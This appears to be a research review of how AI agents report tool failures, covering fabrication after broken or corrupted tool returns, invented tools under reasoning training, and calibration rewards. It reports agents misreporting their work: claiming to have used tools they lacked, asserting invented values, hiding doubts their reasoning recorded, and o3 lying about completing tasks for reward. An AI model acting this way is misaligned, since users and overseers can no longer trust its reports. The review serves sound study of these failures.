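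An agent can become less confident in its wrong answers and still be poorly calibrated. After training, the code agent solved only 18% of the AIME 2024 problems and was still 87% confident on average in the wrong answers that Xuan and colleagues compared. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on AIME 2024 was 0.69, worse than the search agent's 0.53 on Natural Questions. The code agent's ECE was 0.15 on the easier MATH-500 problems.

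Xuan and colleagues also did not measure how noisy the search results were, and one of their later tests raises doubts about noise as the cause. They gave the trained search agent a set of factual questions, first with a fixed copy of Wikipedia and then with live web search, which they describe as noisier. Accuracy rose from 35% to 76%, and the ECE fell from 0.61 to about 0.21. If the agent was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average confidence was 96% to 97% with both sources. A lack of negative feedback could explain the similar confidence, since the agent would not learn from either source that its answer was wrong.

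Alternatively, any candidate answer in the context may raise confidence, whether or not it comes from a search. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between agents, reports an exploratory result of this kind. Agents without the means to check their answers were 45.5% confident on average and right 32.5% of the time. When they first received a wrong answer, which did not come from a search, their confidence rose to 69.2%, while their accuracy barely changed, at 34%.

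Copying may have a similar effect on the probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) finds that retrieved documents inflate these probabilities in search agents, which it calls "copy-inflation". A model that repeats a phrase from a document can give each word a high probability even if the document is wrong. This does not directly explain the stated confidence that Xuan and colleagues measured, but measuring word probabilities instead would not avoid the problem.

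These explanations lead to different predictions about a search that finds nothing. If missing feedback is the cause, a clear message that no relevant page exists should lower the agent's confidence. If candidate answers are the cause, confidence should rise when a page names a plausible answer and stay about the same when a page of equal length names none. Researchers could test both with one model and one set of questions, which would also keep the difference between factual and mathematical tasks from affecting the comparison.

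*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) offers only weak evidence that search makes larger models overconfident. Kale tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on factual questions with and without web search. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Both measures also rose for the other three models, and Kale describes this pattern as overconfidence. But a model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, even if it always claims to be certain. The rest of GPT-5's error must come from underconfidence, unless the accuracy and ECE figures cover different sets of answers. The other three models' figures have the same problem.

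The effect of search also depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of agents that forecast events, search consistently helped with economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm in politics and in science and technology. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

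## What agents report when a tool fails or misleads them

In the simplest failure, the input never arrives. OpenAI tested this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and giving its models the questions anyway. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

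OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour to training, in which reasoning models may learn to lie about having completed a task, or to be overconfident about an uncertain answer, because doing so earns a high reward. The announcement includes no experiment that varied the reward alone, but the gap between the two models at least shows that developers can change the behaviour. The change was smaller in a large set of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, where the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5.

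Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview evaluates "input hallucinations" separately from factual ones, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. This makes sense because knowing many facts does not help a model notice that an attachment is missing. A model that handles missing images well may also still mishandle a truncated table. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

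### Thirty tasks and nine faults

Most tool failures leave something in the transcript, such as an error message or half a table, whereas a removed image leaves nothing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools to see what four agents would report. The agents worked with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and an alternative route to it, and the minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven across tasks. In each faulted run, the software interfered with the first call that matched a chosen target. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up half the time when the agent tried again. The other six types of fault were permanent.

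Each combination of agent, task and compatible fault was run three times, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and marked it correct, a fabrication or an honest failure. A fabrication asserts wrong or unsupported values as fact. "Honest failure" is a generous label, because it also covers runs that ended without any answer.

DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. An agent that recovers well is not necessarily safer when it fails. Haiku reached the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% of runs versus 67.6%), but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's.

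| Fault | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Command ends with an error | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
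| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data and in 15.3% of runs with a denied permission. Among the runs that went wrong, fabrications made up 63% after partial data and 16% after a denial. The 38.3% rate is probably too low, since in 101 of the 324 partial-data runs the fault never fired or changed nothing, for example because the query returned a single row.

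The many honest failures after a denial are partly due to the experiment's design. Kaynar and colleagues prevented agents from changing the file's permissions, which is the obvious repair. When they allowed it, DeepSeek's correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

Most of these runs ended without an invented result, although the incentive explanation might seem to predict guessing after a denial. Guesses about the contents of a private database, like guesses at the tracking number discussed earlier, may be right too rarely for training to have reinforced the habit. Guesses about a missing chart are right more often, which may be why o3 kept answering. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ.

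Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their analysis, the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model for 3.8%. Both shares are small, partly because each run either ends in fabrication or doesn't, so even large differences in rates leave most of the variation between runs unexplained. The tasks and chance presumably account for some of the rest. The ranking depends heavily on one fault, partial data. When that fault is excluded, fabrication rates by fault run from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than the one between models.

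### A total from half the rows

In one run, the agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows and no error. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", which was the correct sum of the rows it had received. The true total was $48,750, so the reported figure was about a third too low.

As with the truncated sales table, the agent didn't invent a number, so "fabrication" is a poor name for its answer. Kaynar and colleagues use the term because they compare the answer with the true total rather than with the rows the agent received. The 38.3% figure therefore includes both invented values and sound calculations on bad data, which readers can't tell apart from the final answer alone.

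Differences between fault types could be due to something else, such as which tool failed. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by changing only what the tool returned and keeping the tool, the timing and the persistence of the fault the same.

| What the tool returned | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 35.2% | 42.0% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 55.6% | 24.7% |
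| A statement that the data were unavailable | 16.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that what a tool returns affects what agents report. The last column shows that agents that learned the data were unavailable found the alternative route more often and did not give up more often. Correct answers rose by nearly as much as fabrication fell.

The agents behind this average differed widely. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a plain denial, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%. How much a clear message helps evidently depends on the agent's ability to use it.

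### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts a faulty return as valid when it first sees it and builds its answer on it. The rival explanation is that agents make something up after many failed attempts, when their context is full of errors and few steps remain. To decide between the two, the researchers counted how often agents had retried a call that visibly failed under the six permanent faults.

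| Retries | Runs | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 19.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 10.9% | 82.2% |

The counts are good evidence against the rival idea, since agents that kept retrying fabricated least. They are weaker evidence for silent ingestion. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so runs with such calls should all fall in the top row and raise its rate. Excluding them would lower that rate from 20.7% to about 15%, leaving only a modest decline across the rows.

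Kaynar and colleagues therefore also counted how often agents repeated the faulted call itself after partial data or malformed output. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. But an agent that noticed the fault might sensibly have switched to another tool, because the same call would have returned the same bad data. Better evidence comes from a prompt that told agents never to invent values. It reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial data, as one would expect if the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

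None of the three explanations fully fits silent ingestion. The missing rows are not a gap in what the model learned in training, and the agent relies on a tool's output rather than its own. Rewards for answering may discourage the agent from checking, but a checked total would have scored better than an answer of $32,000.

### Wrong returns against right answers

The data in these tasks existed only in the test environment, so an agent had little to check a tool's return against. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the agent could often have recognized that a return was wrong. They corrupted the returns of web search, a code interpreter and a sub-agent, which is a second model that does part of the work and reports back. The adoption rate is how often corrupted content that appeared in a tool return reached the final answer.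 The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over 14 models.

| Tool and task | Corruption | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, factual questions | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent, summaries of documents | A false claim in place of a main one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
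| Code, arithmetic | A result up to twice or half the right size, with its sign reversed in half the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a wrong search result can be reasonable. When the corrupted pages named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, a model had good reason to suspect that its stored knowledge was out of date. Each question also had one fixed wrong answer, so a second search would tend to confirm the first. Models adopted wrong answers more often for facts that change quickly, which is appropriate because stored knowledge of those facts is more likely to be out of date.

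That defence doesn't apply to facts that never change, and the override rate for those was still above 50%. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading corrupted search results, several named Albert II instead.

Models did reject some absurd tool results. When pages gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for Germany's chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. But when the wrong answer was a fictitious name, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or an implausible number or date, adoption was 36.9%. The models seem to have checked whether an answer was the right kind of thing more reliably than whether it was true.

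The arithmetic results are harder to excuse, because the right answer doesn't change and the models could usually work it out. The four GPT models solved 85–94% of the problems on their own. With corrupted output from the code interpreter, they gave the wrong result on 49–60% of the problems they could solve, while Muse Glimmer-30B did so on only 4.7%. When the corruption kept the sign of the result, the models together adopted about half of the wrong values on problems they could solve, so a reversed sign evidently helped some of them reject wrong values.

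Six models adopted far more of the wrong values when a tool call returned them (40.2%) than when the user supplied the same output (1.8%) or when it appeared under a heading for background information (3.8%). The source label may not alone explain the gap, because the conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and how the conversation was structured. For example, a model may be more likely to do a sum itself when a user gives it an unexplained number than when it has handed the sum to a program.

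Errors could spread further in larger tasks. In 54 tasks, six models had to find a fact through search or a sub-agent and then use it in a calculation. They got 98–99% right with correct returns and 20–26% when both returns were corrupted. Yang and colleagues also gave part of the search test to four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time and overrode it 33–40% of the time. The problem was therefore not confined to small models, although newer models have since replaced these four at the frontier.

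### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents almost never told users when a tool's answer conflicted with their own. Among final answers that adopted corrupted search results or code output, 4.2% contained a warning. Muse warned users in about half of the search runs where it adopted corrupted results, and without Muse the overall rate was 1.5%.

The models had often detected the conflict. Nearly all of them made more tool calls when the code interpreter's output was corrupted than when it was correct. The evidence is more direct for two Qwen models, whose full reasoning can be read. In the code runs where they gave the user the wrong value, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and included the correct value 73% and 64% of the time.

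GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4% of such runs, but OpenAI releases summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the full text, and summaries can omit doubts. Doubts that do appear in a summary are still informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63% of the available summaries for search runs where it adopted the tool's result, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

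Trusting a program over one's own arithmetic is usually sensible, so a model might state the right value, judge it less reliable and use the program's result instead. That mistake would be defensible, but failing to report the discrepancy would not, since a careful person would at least mention getting two different results. Rewards could produce this behaviour, for instance if a grader scores only a single number and gives no credit for mentioning the discrepancy, but Yang and colleagues did not test the cause.

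They also trained linear probes on three models' activations just after the first return from the code interpreter. The probes separated correct returns from corrupted ones with AUROCs between 0.993 and 1.000. This suggests that in arithmetic, a model's internal state contains a sign that a tool return is wrong, though the probes learned to detect it from labelled examples. A model can also estimate the size and sign of a sum for itself, but not how many rows a database failed to return, so a similar probe might not detect the error in the $32,000 total.

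### Failing to notice and failing to act

An agent may pass on bad data because it didn't notice the problem, as Kaynar and colleagues propose, or because it noticed and carried on, as in the Qwen traces. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured noticing and recovery separately. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In most runs, one call timed out, named a tool that had disappeared, failed because a parameter had been renamed, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20–60% off. Later calls generally worked, although a tool that had disappeared did not come back.

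A second model read what the agent wrote after the tool's return and judged whether the agent had treated the return as a problem. Agents did in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a wrong value, and 26.8% of runs with nothing wrong. Detection rates for the three explicit errors were within one percentage point of each other, even though the errors called for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of a return.

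The false alarms make the middle figure look better than it is. Suppose that agents which miss a wrong value still raise an unrelated complaint 26.8% of the time. If d is the share of wrong values that they really notice, then

d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588,

which gives d ≈ 0.44. The same correction leaves detection of explicit errors at about 88%. On this rough estimate, agents missed more than half of the wrong values.

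The agents may have missed fewer problems than reported, because Kraishan counts an agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it as having missed it. The judging model's labels also matched a human coder's only 86% of the time. Both limitations apply to all the runs, so neither is likely to explain the whole 32-point gap between explicit errors and wrong values.

Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a problem (55.6% of runs) as when they did not (55.7%). Explicit errors distort this comparison because they are easier to notice but can be harder to work around. Among runs with the same type of fault, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed the problem, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also controlled for differences between models.

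Noticing a fault may still help an agent report honestly. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated service ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user changes nothing in the service, so it can count as having recovered. The measure is also noisy, since even two fault-free runs matched in only 63.3% of cases. A missing tool lowered recovery to 39.9%, but the other three faults had no clear effect.

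*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that agents can work around a faulty tool once they know what is wrong. Each of its 1,106 tasks had at least one faulty tool and a valid way around it. The best of the twelve models solved 51.3% of them. With hints aimed at the particular fault, the models solved many of the tasks they had failed. But the hints included advice on how to recover, which helps with the response as well as the diagnosis, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of noticing the fault.

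Agents that express doubt do not reliably act on it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when it hedged more in its first step. They compared correct search results with misleading ones and with none, keeping the prompt and available actions the same. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

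| What search returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| Nothing useful | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Unrelated passages every time | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did far better with no evidence than with misleading evidence. The scores don't measure how often the models asserted something false, because a model that correctly judged the passages irrelevant and answered "I could not find it" would also earn almost nothing. The models are also old. Still, the result shows that an agent can give worse answers with a tool than without one.

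Qwen's score recovered to 39.1 when only the first tool return was misleading and later ones were correct. A correct return can therefore help an agent recover whether or not it has identified the earlier one as bad. Detecting a bad return doesn't supply the missing fact, so when Zhang, Wan and colleagues used a filter that caught nearly all the misleading returns, Qwen had to rely on its stored knowledge and its answers improved only a little.

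These experiments suggest that why an agent reports a wrong result depends on whether it has anything to check the tool's return against. An agent that receives half a table and no error message usually has nothing, so its total is more likely wrong because it didn't notice the missing rows. An agent that asks a program to do a sum can often estimate the result itself, so it may notice the error, write down the right number and still report the wrong one. If the return in the revenue task had also given the full number of rows, the agent could have checked whether any were missing. It is less certain that it would have told the user, because the models in the study by Yang and colleagues rarely warned users of conflicts they had already written about.

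## Does more reasoning reduce or increase made-up claims?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Developers can train models to do more of this, and can often adjust the amount at run time. The extra reasoning might help an agent notice that half a table is missing, or it might only produce a longer argument for a wrong number. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but both of the main fault experiments in the previous section contain results that suggest the opposite.

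### Calling a tool that does not exist

In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025, revised April 2026), Yin, Sha and colleagues tested what models do when the tool they need is missing. They chose 296 tools, had ChatGPT-4o write requests that only the matching tool could fulfil, then withheld that tool. In one version, the user named the tool but the model had no tools. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

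A reply counted as a hallucination if the model claimed to use the missing tool, called the irrelevant one or answered the question directly. For example, a user told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with the get_restaurant_address tool. The model replied that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning on synthetic tool tasks, in two runs with the same data, reward and training settings. In one run the model had to think before calling a tool, and in the other it called tools directly. The first row of the table compares these two runs, and the other rows compare existing models with and without reasoning.

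| Model | No tool: without → with reasoning | Irrelevant tool: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after tool training | 41.4% → 90.2% | 63.6% → 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, two versions | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, two versions | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
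| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2, two versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated in 34.8% of cases with no tool and 54.7% with an irrelevant one. Training without thinking raised these rates a little, and training with thinking raised them much more. The rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics problems, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause. The model still followed instructions nearly as well as before, and its scores on two tests of this skill fell by less than three points.

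However, the model that thought first also learned the task much better. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's reached only 0.28. Stronger training of any kind might make a model more likely to call tools. Yin and colleagues saved copies during training, so they could check this by testing a copy from when the thinking model's reward was also 0.28.

Turning on thinking in an already trained model had a much smaller effect when there was no tool. Out of 296 requests, the increase was four replies for Qwen3-8B and eleven for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's increase was much larger with an irrelevant tool, but the prompts also differed in that case, because the thinking version told the model to reason first and then call functions.

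The rewards could plausibly explain the training results. Every synthetic task came with the tools needed to solve it, and every mathematics problem had an answer, so the model could never get a reward by reporting that a tool was missing. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) likewise suggests that scoring only the final answer causes the problem. But hallucination rose far less in the run without thinking, which used the same rewards. The self-evidence explanation could account for this difference if a model that writes "I will use the address tool" then continues as though the tool existed. Nobody has tested this by editing the model's thought.

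### Internal changes and two remedies

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause in the model's activations, which they compared before and after the mathematics training using a similarity measure that runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). On mathematics problems the similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer, but on requests for tools it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They concluded that reasoning training preserves how the model processes the kinds of task it was trained on but disrupts how it processes others.

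An appendix to the same paper weakens that conclusion. After training on tool tasks, the model's activations shifted about equally for tool requests and mathematics, with similarity falling to around 0.87 for both. This shift was smaller than the one after mathematics training, yet hallucination rose to 90.2%. The size of the shift is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will invent a tool.

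Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the trained model. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given lowered its hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of responses, in which the preferred one admitted that the tool was missing, lowered the rate to 55.8% but also reduced the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but two remedies tested on one small model are too little evidence for that conclusion.

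### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem without tools. It contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one, a dog's owner gives a dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. Two models with reasoning training abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They also abstained less often in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on.

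Increasing the reasoning budget of one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate, but it abstained as often as before on one set of mathematics questions and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, much as Qwen's did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Such doubts are weak evidence that a model has recognised an unanswerable question, because some reasoning models write "Wait" and criticise themselves on answerable questions too.

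Both of those reasoning models learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, which may matter. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared training recipes on factual questions. Models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Most models trained with only one of the two stages became less accurate, including one of the two that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

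But the recipe doesn't explain everything. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed a model with published training stages and found that it abstained less once reinforcement learning was added after the other stages. DeepSeek-R1 also had the full recipe, but it invented missing tools more often than V3. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here because it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

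The best-known figures on this question also need careful reading. They come from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 and 16% for the older o1. Accuracy also rose, from 47% to 59%, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%. Of the 29 additional percentage points, 12 were right answers and 17 were wrong.

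That looks like a greater willingness to guess. o1 is also a reasoning model, so the comparison isn't between reasoning and no reasoning. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the rise deserved dozens of headlines.

### Judging what a tool returned

Reasoning reduced fabrication in the fault experiments. Kaynar and colleagues reran their broken-tool tasks with the agents' step-by-step reasoning removed, so that each agent went straight to its next action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, with increases for all four agents and all nine types of fault. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%.

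Reasoning hardly changed the rate of correct answers, which was 45.6% with it and 45.5% without. Honest failures must therefore have fallen from 37.1% with reasoning to 28.9% without it. Reasoning helped these agents admit that they had no answer, whereas it had the opposite effect on the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench.

Kaynar and colleagues think that an agent that writes out its reasoning can note that a result looks incomplete before using it. This is plausible, and it suggests that agents catch some truncated tables. But an agent's earlier thoughts also serve as notes for later steps, so removing them may have caused errors by making the agent lose track of the task.

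Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit in the Qwen3 models they tested. The table gives the share of corrupted returns that reached the final answer, first for each model's standard version and then for its thinking version.

| Model and measure | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, all items | 81.9% → 63.1% | 42.2% → 32.5% | 52.2% → 39.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, all items | 75.7% → 57.7% | 38.6% → 35.5% | 37.9% → 19.2% |
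| Qwen3-30B, items it could answer alone | 75.2% → 38.5% | 21.5% → 24.0% | 52.2% → 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, items it could answer alone | 66.4% → 44.1% | 21.4% → 22.7% | 34.0% → 17.0% |

The thinking versions were much better at arithmetic without a tool, which would make a wrong result easier to spot. Better arithmetic can't fully explain the improvement, because the improvement remains for search and for sums that each version could do on its own. There was no improvement with summaries from a sub-agent, where the models never saw the original documents. Qwen3-30B's thinking version also did slightly worse when the code interpreter's result was wildly wrong, adopting 30.9% of those values, compared with 26.8% for the non-thinking version.

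### What separates the good results from the bad

Model size does not explain the conflict. Reasoning was associated with more invented tools in every model that Yin and colleagues compared, from 4 billion parameters to a trillion, although the increases were mostly smaller in the large models. It was associated with less fabrication in all four agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested, including Llama-3.1-8B. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B invented more tools but accepted fewer bad tool outputs, though the two results may come from different releases.

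A second possibility is that training models to reason increases made-up claims, while reasoning at run time reduces them. This fits the largest effects, since the jump to 90.2% came from training and Kaynar and colleagues changed only what agents did at run time. The other results fit less well. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the thinking versions had been trained to reason, yet they did better. Switching on thinking in Qwen3-32B, with no new training, slightly increased invented tools.

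The nature of the task best fits these results. In most of the harmful cases, the transcript couldn't settle the question because the tool or the dog's weight was missing. More reasoning can't supply the missing information, but it can produce a plausible substitute. In the helpful cases, the agent had a result or an error message to compare with the task or with its own estimate. Reasoning can also help a model recall stored facts. Yao and colleagues report that the same switch in Qwen3-32B raised its accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 61.1% to 65.1%.

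This interpretation is based mainly on comparisons between experiments that differ in many other ways, and there are exceptions. In case studies from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), thinking helped a coordinating agent detect unavailable tools and find another approach, but it also sometimes led the agent to conclude that a resource was inaccessible without trying it.

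### Frontier models in 2026

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked the same models both kinds of question. They recorded a weak agent's work on software tasks and asked stronger models 529 questions about the record. About a fifth of the questions tested whether a model would recognise that the record was not enough to determine the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

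| Reasoning effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, limits of the record | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, limits of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 58.7 | 86.4 | 80.8 |
| Low | 80.3 | 64.4 | 94.9 | 77.9 |
| Medium | 82.2 | 63.5 | 94.1 | 76.9 |
| High | 83.9 | 61.5 | 96.6 | 84.3 |
| Highest | 86.2 | 64.4 | 95.3 | 78.6 |

Even a little reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-5.5's errors on questions that the record could answer. At low reasoning effort, 23 of its 27 errors were on questions about the limits of the record. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention in particular. The evidence for harm is thin, because GPT-5.5's score on the questions about limits fell by at most four answers, and Sonnet's improved somewhat. The results do support the view that reasoning helps far more when the record contains the answer.

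Reasoning can also introduce errors when the evidence is available. In a simulated world of rooms, fires and floods, Liu and colleagues asked models to predict the consequences of actions. Sonnet's error rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the highest effort, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 25%. The researchers suggest that a longer simulation gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate state. In chess, by contrast, reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%, though the model had only 256 tokens to answer when it wasn't using reasoning.

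Newer models have since overtaken both of these. Artificial Analysis publishes results for the current ones at several effort settings on its test of factual recall. From high to maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, which implies that wrong answers stayed at 12–13% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to get worse with more effort, since the hallucination rate that Huxiu reported for it at high effort is well above Artificial Analysis's own figure for medium effort. More effort therefore doesn't affect guessing in the same way across current models, at least when they answer from stored knowledge. The test gives them no tools, so it doesn't measure whether more effort would make them invent a missing one.

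## Can training or outside checks keep claims to the evidence?

More reasoning doesn't reliably keep an agent's claims to its evidence, and researchers disagree about what else to try. Some want to train the model to state its confidence honestly or say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Others want separate software, or a second model, to check its claims before a user sees them. Training could in principle use signs of uncertainty inside the model that don't appear in the transcript. An outside check doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement of its own work.

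### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for question answering usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty, so that the reward is

R = Y − (q − Y)²,

where q is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of success, and by choosing the answer with the highest chance.

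Some other penalties encourage honest confidence but not right answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

Xuan and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that search. They objected that under the formula above, a right answer at zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one. Their own reward is

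- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer
- −β₂q² for a wrong answer

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. Every right answer now earns at least 1, and no wrong answer earns more than 0.

| Answer and stated confidence | Brier-based reward | Separated reward, weights 1 and 1 | Separated reward, weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Wrong, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
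| Wrong, 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −1.62 |

The separated reward favours honest confidence only if its two weights are equal. Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero gives the best report,

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)),

which is p when β₁ = β₂. With weights of 1 and 2 and a true chance of 0.5, the best report is 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33, so a perfectly trained agent would claim 33% confidence in answers that are right half the time. Xuan and colleagues don't give the weights they used. Unequal weights would do limited harm, because the distorted reports keep answers in the same order, and a developer who knew the weights could convert them back.

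With equal weights, the separated reward is the Brier-based reward with more weight on correctness. The extra weight matters most on hard questions. An agent that honestly reports a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 points on average under the Brier-based reward and 0.11 under the separated one (with both weights at 1), so the Brier-based reward gives it almost no incentive to try.

### How much calibration improved

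Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Training with the ordinary reward produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the ECE to 0.03, and accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

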